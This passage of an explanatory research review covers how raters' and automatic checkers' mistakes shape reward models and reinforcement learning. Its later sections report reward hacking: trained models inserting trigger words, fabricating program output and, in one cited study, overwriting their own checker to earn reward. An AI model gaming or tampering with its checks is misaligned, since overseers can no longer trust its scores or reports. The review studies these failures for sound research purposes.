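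This bonus has little effect on the reward model's accuracy. A better reply without the cue still scores higher if raters would choose it more than 53% of the time when neither reply has the cue. But when two replies are equally good, raters pick the one with the cue 53% of the time, while the reward model scores it higher every time. A chatbot trained to raise its score can get the bonus by adding the cue to every reply.

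Other kinds of mistakes affect the scores differently. In the table, A is better than B. The "true" difference is the difference in their scores that the reward model would learn from unlimited choices by raters who made no mistakes.

| Raters' mistake | Learned difference if the true one is 0.10 | Learned difference if the true one is 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| They flip 10% of choices at random | 0.08 | 0.78 |
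| They add two points to both replies before comparing | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| They add 0.12 for a cue that only B has | −0.02 | 0.88 |

As with pass-or-fail labels, random flips shrink the differences between the replies' scores but leave A ahead. The two extra points cancel because only the difference between replies matters. The bonus for the cue doesn't cancel, and the reward model learns to score the cue as part of what makes a reply good. As a result, B gets the higher score when A is only slightly better.

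A model can learn that raters usually prefer something and then prefer it every time, which may explain some of what Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Raters chose structured replies 65.5% of the time in the training data, while the reward models chose them 89.5% of the time in the controlled test. But people in that test liked the added structure about as much as the models did, so it isn't clear that this preference is a mistake. The models failed more clearly on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the majority of raters on more than half of the pairs.

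Real reward models also fail to fit many of the human choices they are trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a model with 435 million parameters whose training data included 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic. After training, the model still gave the rejected reply the higher score in 26% of these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, labelling the same pairs, agreed with the human choice in 86% of those where the reward model matched that choice both before and after training on them, but in only 34% of those where it failed to match both times.

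The reward model may have filtered out raters' careless choices that GPT-4 Turbo also labeled as mistakes. Or the two models may rate helpfulness by a similar standard that differs from the raters'. Their agreement can't distinguish between these explanations, because AI judges often make the same errors.

All else being equal, the *SEAL* reward model also scored eloquent replies about 0.8 points higher than others, and harmless replies about 2.1 points higher. An earlier version, trained without the human comparisons, had scored eloquent replies 1.4 points higher. Training on those comparisons seems here to have reduced a bias that the model already had.

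### Why studies disagree about systematic errors

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, added artificial mistakes to ratings to see which kinds do the most harm. They trained reward models on comparisons rated on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They either moved ratings by one level, which they call systematic noise, or replaced them with random levels. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing scores 50%. Training on unaltered ratings gave an accuracy of 84.3%.

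| Ratings changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every rating by one level, with up and down equally likely, did no visible harm. These errors were too small to reverse a choice, since a one-level move can turn "slightly better" into a tie but not into "slightly worse". They were also random, so nothing about the replies predicted their direction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about raters who consistently favour long replies.

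Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) found in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* that systematic rating errors hurt a model's predictions more than random ones. They trained a small model to combine scores from ten AI judges and predict simulated human raters' scores from 0 to 10. They then replaced some raters with flawed versions and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the model explained. $R^2$ was about 0.58 with the original raters and stayed above 0.50 when 30% of them added random noise of up to three points. It fell below 0.40 when half of the raters were consistently too generous or too harsh, or avoided extreme scores.

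This measure counts a constant offset as a mistake even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose three replies deserve 4, 6 and 8, and a model gives them 6, 8 and 10. Every comparison between them comes out right, but $R^2$ is −0.5, which is worse than giving all three the average score. In a reward model trained on comparisons, the extra two points would cancel. (They would not cancel if a generous rater scored one reply and a harsh rater scored the other.)

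Neither study added a bias towards a particular feature of the replies. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this kind of systematic error into a lasting bonus for replies with that feature.

### Larger reward models

Nobody seems to have trained reward models of many sizes on the same biased raters and measured how much of the bias each one learned. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, who trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as the labels. They tested the models on three kinds of comparison:

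- On replies that were well written but wrong, irrelevant or incomplete, loss fell steadily with more training data and larger models.
- On questions with a definite answer, such as maths and coding problems, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- On comparisons that depended on a rater's taste, neither size nor data brought a clear improvement.

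Wang and colleagues suggest that style partly explains the lack of improvement on matters of taste. Their models became more neutral about features such as length as training scaled up, while some tests rewarded a preference for them. If so, the larger models did not simply become better at predicting people's biases. But the StackExchange voters were not the test raters, so a larger model could have learned the voters' biases more accurately and still failed to predict the raters' biases.

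Size didn't help with judging creative writing either. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which compares pieces of writing matched for objective quality, models with 27 billion parameters did worse than versions with 7 billion. Standard reward models matched the preferred choice 52.7% of the time, while those that wrote out their reasoning before judging reached 81.8%. The test treats the raters' choice as correct, so a low score could mean that a model ignored a bias or that it failed to learn a genuine preference.

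Other evidence suggests that larger models copy more of their supervisors' mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Perez and colleagues, who found that language models' tendency to agree with users generally increased with size. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters but averaged the results across models, so their main figures don't show the effect of size.

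### TruthfulQA and common falsehoods

Language models also learn from the mistakes of the people who wrote their pretraining text. Lin, Hilton and Evans published a test in 2022, TruthfulQA, that measures how often models repeat such mistakes. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the test's 817 questions as mostly about false beliefs and common misconceptions, in areas such as health, law and finance. The original study found that larger models tended to be less truthful. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) recounts that a model with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than one with 125 million.

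A very small model may do better on this test because it hasn't yet learned what people commonly believe. A larger model has learned the popular answer, and may need to be larger still, or to be trained on better text, before it reliably distinguishes that answer from the true one.

Later results broadly fit this explanation. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 models from 16 families, none yet trained on human ratings. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as models grew to a certain size, then rose. Amin puts the turning point at about 0.12 billion parameters for the OPT family, 3.5 billion for Pythia and 7 billion for Falcon. In the Phi and Qwen3 families, which were trained on more carefully selected data, scores did not fall at any size tested. Across 34 recent models from ten developers, those that did better on a reasoning test also tended to do better on TruthfulQA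 (correlation 0.72).

The estimated turning points are imprecise. For Pythia, the margin of error runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, which extends past the largest model in the family, at 12 billion. Across all eight Pythia models, the correlation between reasoning and truthfulness was −0.989, so any recovery in truthfulness among the largest ones was probably small. Amin also can't separate the effect of better data from other changes between generations of models, and newer models may have seen the questions during training. Still, the early finding does not hold for language models in general, because whether a larger model repeats more falsehoods depends on the range of sizes and on the training data.

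### Correcting the supervisor with trusted labels

Developers can counter a known bias by adding training examples that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of replies in which neither had a given feature, rewrote the rejected reply to include it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other reply. This lowered the average rate of disagreement with raters from 39.4% to 32.5% without reducing scores on RewardBench. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattering agreement, because the reward models had not overvalued those features. The method assumes that the developer has correctly identified what the reward model overvalues.

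A small set of trusted labels can correct biases that nobody has identified. The flawed supervisor labels a large set of examples and also the trusted ones, so the developer can see how its labels differ from the correct ones. In a simplified form of the method in Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, the student minimizes

$$L_{\text{flawed, large set}} + a\,\bigl(L_{\text{trusted}} - L_{\text{flawed, same examples}}\bigr),$$

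where each $L$ is the average loss on those labels. With $a = 0$, the student learns only from the flawed supervisor. With $a = 1$, the correction removes the bias on average, but it may be very noisy if there are few trusted labels.

A value in between is often best. Let $B$ be the size of the bias in each training step, $n$ the number of trusted labels, and $S$ the noise per trusted label that the flawed labels can't help to remove. If flawed labels are almost unlimited, and the developer also tunes how much weight they get, the best correction strength is

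$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}.$$

With $B^2 = 1$ and $S = 100$, it is 0.33 for 50 trusted labels and 0.91 for 1,000.

Frankel and colleagues tested this on reward models with 3 billion parameters. They kept the human choices for 5% of the training pairs and used smaller AI models to label the rest. The AI labels differed from human choices mostly on features such as length and formatting. The table shows how often the trained reward models matched human choices on new pairs.

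| AI labeler | Labeler's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction ($a=1$) | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

In the bottom row, the untrained labeler agreed with people no more often than chance, yet the tuned correction still scored five points higher than human labels alone. Some of the improvement in the other rows may therefore come from steadier training rather than from information the labelers provided.

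The correction also assumes that the trusted examples are a random sample of the inputs the flawed supervisor labels, and that the trusted labels are right. In these experiments, a label counted as right if it matched what people chose, so the method could remove an AI labeler's preference for long replies but not one that the human raters shared. Correcting people's mistakes would require a better supervisor, and the freelancers' experience suggests that giving a non-expert 20 minutes and a search engine is not enough.

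### Modelling what the rater believed

Another proposal is to keep the flawed labels but interpret them differently. A rater who approves a wrong legal answer probably wants a correct one and believes this answer is correct. If developers could model what raters believed about each reply, they could train a system to pursue what the raters wanted instead of whatever earned their approval.

A developer can't separate raters' beliefs from their values using the labels alone. Suppose raters approve every fluent answer. They may value fluency, or they may value truth and believe that fluent answers are true, and both explanations predict the same labels. The developer needs outside evidence about the raters' beliefs, such as their stated reasons or how they rate answers after someone has pointed out the errors.

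The model of the raters' beliefs can be inexact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent the beliefs they actually hold. Language models' internal representations might provide such a model, since language models learn a great deal from human text about what people notice and misunderstand. The idea is still preliminary, and too flexible a model brings back the original ambiguity, because it can explain almost any label as either a mistaken belief or an unusual preference.

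## Reinforcement learning from checkers that make mistakes

In the training described so far, the student had no influence over which inputs its supervisor labelled. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers that the supervisor judges, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If some kind of wrong answer scores well, the student writes more of it, so the supervisor's error rate rises.

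Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with an automatic checker as the supervisor. The checker compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's program against a set of tests. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers' mistakes. It reports that programs comparing answers with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats, while AI judges and code tests mostly err by accepting wrong answers.

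### Training on groups of answers

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps for each question:

1. The student writes several answers.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
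4. An update to the student's parameters makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that question.

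### The effect of random errors

Suppose the checker passes a wrong answer with probability $a$ and fails a right one with probability $b$, whatever else the answer contains. Let $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the checker gives. The average reward then follows the same formula as noisy pass-or-fail labels:

$$E[\tilde r \mid r] = a(1-r) + (1-b)\,r = a + (1-a-b)\,r.$$

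Every answer's reward includes the constant $a$, so subtracting the group's average removes it. This leaves the true reward multiplied by $J = 1-a-b$. In this example, 40% of the student's answers are right. The noisy checker passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, so $J$ is 0.7.

| | Perfect checker | Noisy checker |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a right answer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.2 |
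| Average over all answers | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Right answers, relative to that average | +0.6 | +0.42 |
| Wrong answers, relative to that average | −0.4 | −0.28 |

The noisy checker still favours right answers, but 30% less strongly. If it instead failed 70% of right answers and passed 50% of wrong ones, $J$ would be −0.2, and training would make wrong answers more common.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a prediction about the course of training. If $w$ is the share of wrong answers to a question, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

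$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

The share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero when $J$ is positive, drifts when $J$ is zero and grows when $J$ is negative. So random errors that leave $J$ positive change how fast the student learns but not the result it approaches. If the student always gets a question wrong, it will keep getting it wrong even with a perfect checker, because there is no right answer to reinforce.

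Rad and colleagues estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, but their equation implies a larger slowdown late in training. If the checker flips a quarter of its verdicts, cutting wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect checker, and cutting them to 1% takes about five times as long. With a perfect checker, a rare wrong answer gets a large negative advantage because its group's standard deviation, which the advantage is divided by, is small. Random rejections keep the standard deviation high, which makes the negative advantage smaller.

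Rad and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, got better at programming when $J$ was positive and worse when $J$ was negative, but they trained it for only two passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that with $J = 0.3$, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of right answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. A student that learns more slowly also finishes with a lower score when the amount of training is fixed.

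### How much random error models tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed all the rewards on a random share of them. When they reversed the rewards on 40% of the problems, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when they reversed none. At 50%, where the rewards carry no information, training failed.

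Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why a student can learn despite so many reversals. Reversing every reward in a group exactly reverses every advantage, so reversing a share $p$ of groups multiplies the average signal by $1-2p$. At 40%, a fifth of the signal is left. When they trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, its average score was within one point of the error-free result with up to 20% of groups reversed, and about two points below it with 30%. Given the margins of error, the true losses could be somewhat larger.

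Plesner and colleagues found that random errors on single answers did more harm than reversals of whole groups, the opposite of what Lv and colleagues expected. With a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864 when errors hit single answers and 0.891 when they hit whole groups, compared with 0.900 without errors. One likely reason is that a single error can give different rewards to equally correct answers. If all eight answers to a question are right and the checker rejects one at random, that answer has an advantage of about −2.6. Reversing the whole group would leave all eight rewards equal and teach the student nothing. The false signals from single errors cancel out on average, but they make training noisier.

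This tolerance varies between models. Qwen2.5-3B also withstood reversed rewards on 40% of questions, though it learned more slowly than the 7-billion-parameter version. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than either even with correct rewards. When rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero. The formula gives a $J$ of 0.4 here, so learning should only have slowed.

Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models learned in pretraining. They also rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers, and its score still peaked at 70.2%. It later got worse because it kept re-examining its work until it ran out of room to answer. So most of the rise from 5% didn't depend on the checker distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 72% with noisy rewards is weaker evidence about learning from noise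 than it seems.

Some of the Qwen results may also reflect memorized test questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards improved a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain comes from memorization, a quirk of the training algorithm, or the model's general strength.

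### Mistakes the student can trigger

The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout training. If the checker's mistakes depend on something the student can put in its answers, the student can change both. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They had the checker make one kind of mistake at a time and measured each student's accuracy after training.

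| Checker's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
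| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the two models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. Random errors by the checker mostly delayed their progress, but when it rejected half of OLMo3-7B's right answers, that model was still well behind at the end of training.

Systematic rejections did little harm, because the students learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

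Systematic acceptances did much more damage. The student rewarded for "Certainly" began its answers with the word, though its working was mostly sound. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer passed, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled. The student rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code that it couldn't run, then made up the output. Training reinforced this habit until the student had almost stopped giving right answers.

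### What makes a mistake exploitable

To find out which mistakes a student exploits, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases, each of which earned a pass in one training run. Two quantities largely predicted the outcome: how often the phrase appeared before training, and its *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing it. A positive value means that these answers are better than average.

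| Phrase that earns a pass | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A phrase that wrongly earns a pass from the checker does the most damage when it is common and tends to appear in bad answers. With "reason step by", the student ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase that appears in bad answers tends to die out, because right answers also earn a pass and are becoming more common. A phrase that appears in good answers spreads along with them, and then learning stalls. "Add the first" started out in better answers than "let me verify" and did more harm as a result.

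For training to reinforce a trick, the student also has to produce it at least occasionally. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters never wrote "python" in this task, so that loophole had almost no effect on it. Tricks that require hitting a target can also be hard to learn. When the checker passed answers whose length fell within a certain range, most students learned to exploit it late and only partly. Exploiting the length grader would be easier because there is no upper limit.

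A student may not learn to exploit a trick that works only some of the time. When "python" earned a pass 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the student did not exploit it at all. Right answers always passed, so training reinforced them more than the trick. This protection is probably weaker on problems that the student can hardly ever solve, because there are few right answers to reinforce. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models that could overwrite their own checker went back to doing so most readily when they earned few rewards honestly.

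Given these results, a checker's error rate before training is a poor guide to how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate.

### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

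A student *over-optimizes* a flawed reward when further training raises the reward but makes the answers worse. If the checker accepts a share $p$ of answers, and a share $q$ of the accepted answers is wrong, then $p(1-q)$ of all answers are both accepted and right. If $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 50% to 70%, the share of answers that are both accepted and right falls from 25% to 18%.

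*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on how common accepted wrong answers are at the start of training. When their share was 0.5 at the start, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout the recorded training. When it was 0.1, both kept rising.

Over-optimization also happens with checkers that nobody has deliberately damaged. Gupta and Joshi report that one AI judge was susceptible to phrases that sound like the start of reasoning, and 94% of the student's outputs became "Thought Process:". *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit that found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined in two collections of programming problems accepted a wrong solution. But a student doesn't always learn to exploit such loopholes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, incomplete tests for simple Python problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely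 changed accuracy on new problems, and the student didn't learn to produce more of the wrong programs that passed.

Using a correct checker occasionally can help. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, students that would have stalled kept improving. Preventing the "python" collapse required a correct checker on every other step. In most cases the students kept using the trick but learned to combine it with correct working.

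### The dispute over wrong answer keys

A checker that works perfectly can still give wrong rewards if its answer key is wrong. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B came within 5% of its usual MATH-500 accuracy after training on an entirely wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker failed to recognize a right answer in a different format. They then went through the whole set using GPT-5 models and manual checks, and removed 16.4% of it.

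They then trained the same model on the 12,769 problems whose answers really were wrong. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, 10.0 lower on problems from AIME (a harder competition) and 8.5 lower on problems from AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. When given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

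The formula helps explain this. On a question with a wrong key, the checker fails every right answer, so $b = 1$ and $J = -a$, where $a$ is how often the student's wrong answers match the key. The student learns very little from the question if it rarely makes the mistake in the key, but training reinforces that mistake if the student makes it often. In this experiment, the wrong answers came from the student model itself, which earned about two and a half times as much reward from them as from correct ones.

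Using random whole numbers as the answer key did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. This is surprising, because a random number rarely matches any of the model's answers. Normalization may partly explain this. If one of 16 answers matches the key by luck, its advantage is about 3.9, so a few lucky matches could have a large effect.

Zhu and Kang's correction undermines the claim that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys, but it doesn't refute Lv and colleagues' result. Gupta and Joshi point out that the two studies used different kinds of error. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a question, every wrong answer passed, so training favoured no particular mistake. The measured losses are also closer than the titles suggest. Reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, and making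 half of the answer key wrong lowered it by a little over three, although the models were different. Zhu and Kang are more convincing when they argue that purely random reversals are unrealistic, since a fixed answer key repeats the same mistake every time.

Zhu and Kang also tested real human errors in a data set for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected errors in 372, or 62%. On a corrected test set, five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. A training method designed to compensate for random errors did not consistently help, even with an estimate of the error rate. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from learning the annotators' mistakes and how much from having fewer correct examples, because Zhu and Kang did not train a model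 on the correct 38% alone.

### Larger judges and larger students

Some evidence suggests that a larger judge is a better supervisor. Plesner and colleagues replaced their program tests with AI judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, close to its 0.900 with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Each result comes from a single training run, and the judges differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as in size.

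But a large judge can have simple weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which researchers replaced answers with single symbols or stock opening phrases. Llama-3-70B accepted these 81% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 67%, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. Adding more judges may not help much, because the errors of AI judges are strongly correlated.

A larger student produces more right answers for training to reinforce, but it may also be better at finding loopholes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with the small model GPT-4o-mini judging their answers against a list of criteria. A panel of other models rated the larger students' answers more highly. But as training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria for which the judge newly gave credit. This share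 grew at a similar rate for all three sizes, so the larger students were no less prone to exploiting the judge.

Other studies report mixed results. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable students exploited a flawed reward more, but reports a case of the opposite. Its students could support an answer with a certificate that a program checks, and those that were better at producing certificates bluffed less. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model and saw the same delays, stalls and collapse as in their smaller models.

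There is little evidence about larger students. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few train models with more than 32 billion parameters. Zhu and Kang's database experiment is an exception. It included five models, one with 32 billion parameters and four with between 70 and 685 billion, and all five did worse with the uncorrected human labels. However, the five models came from four developers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size.
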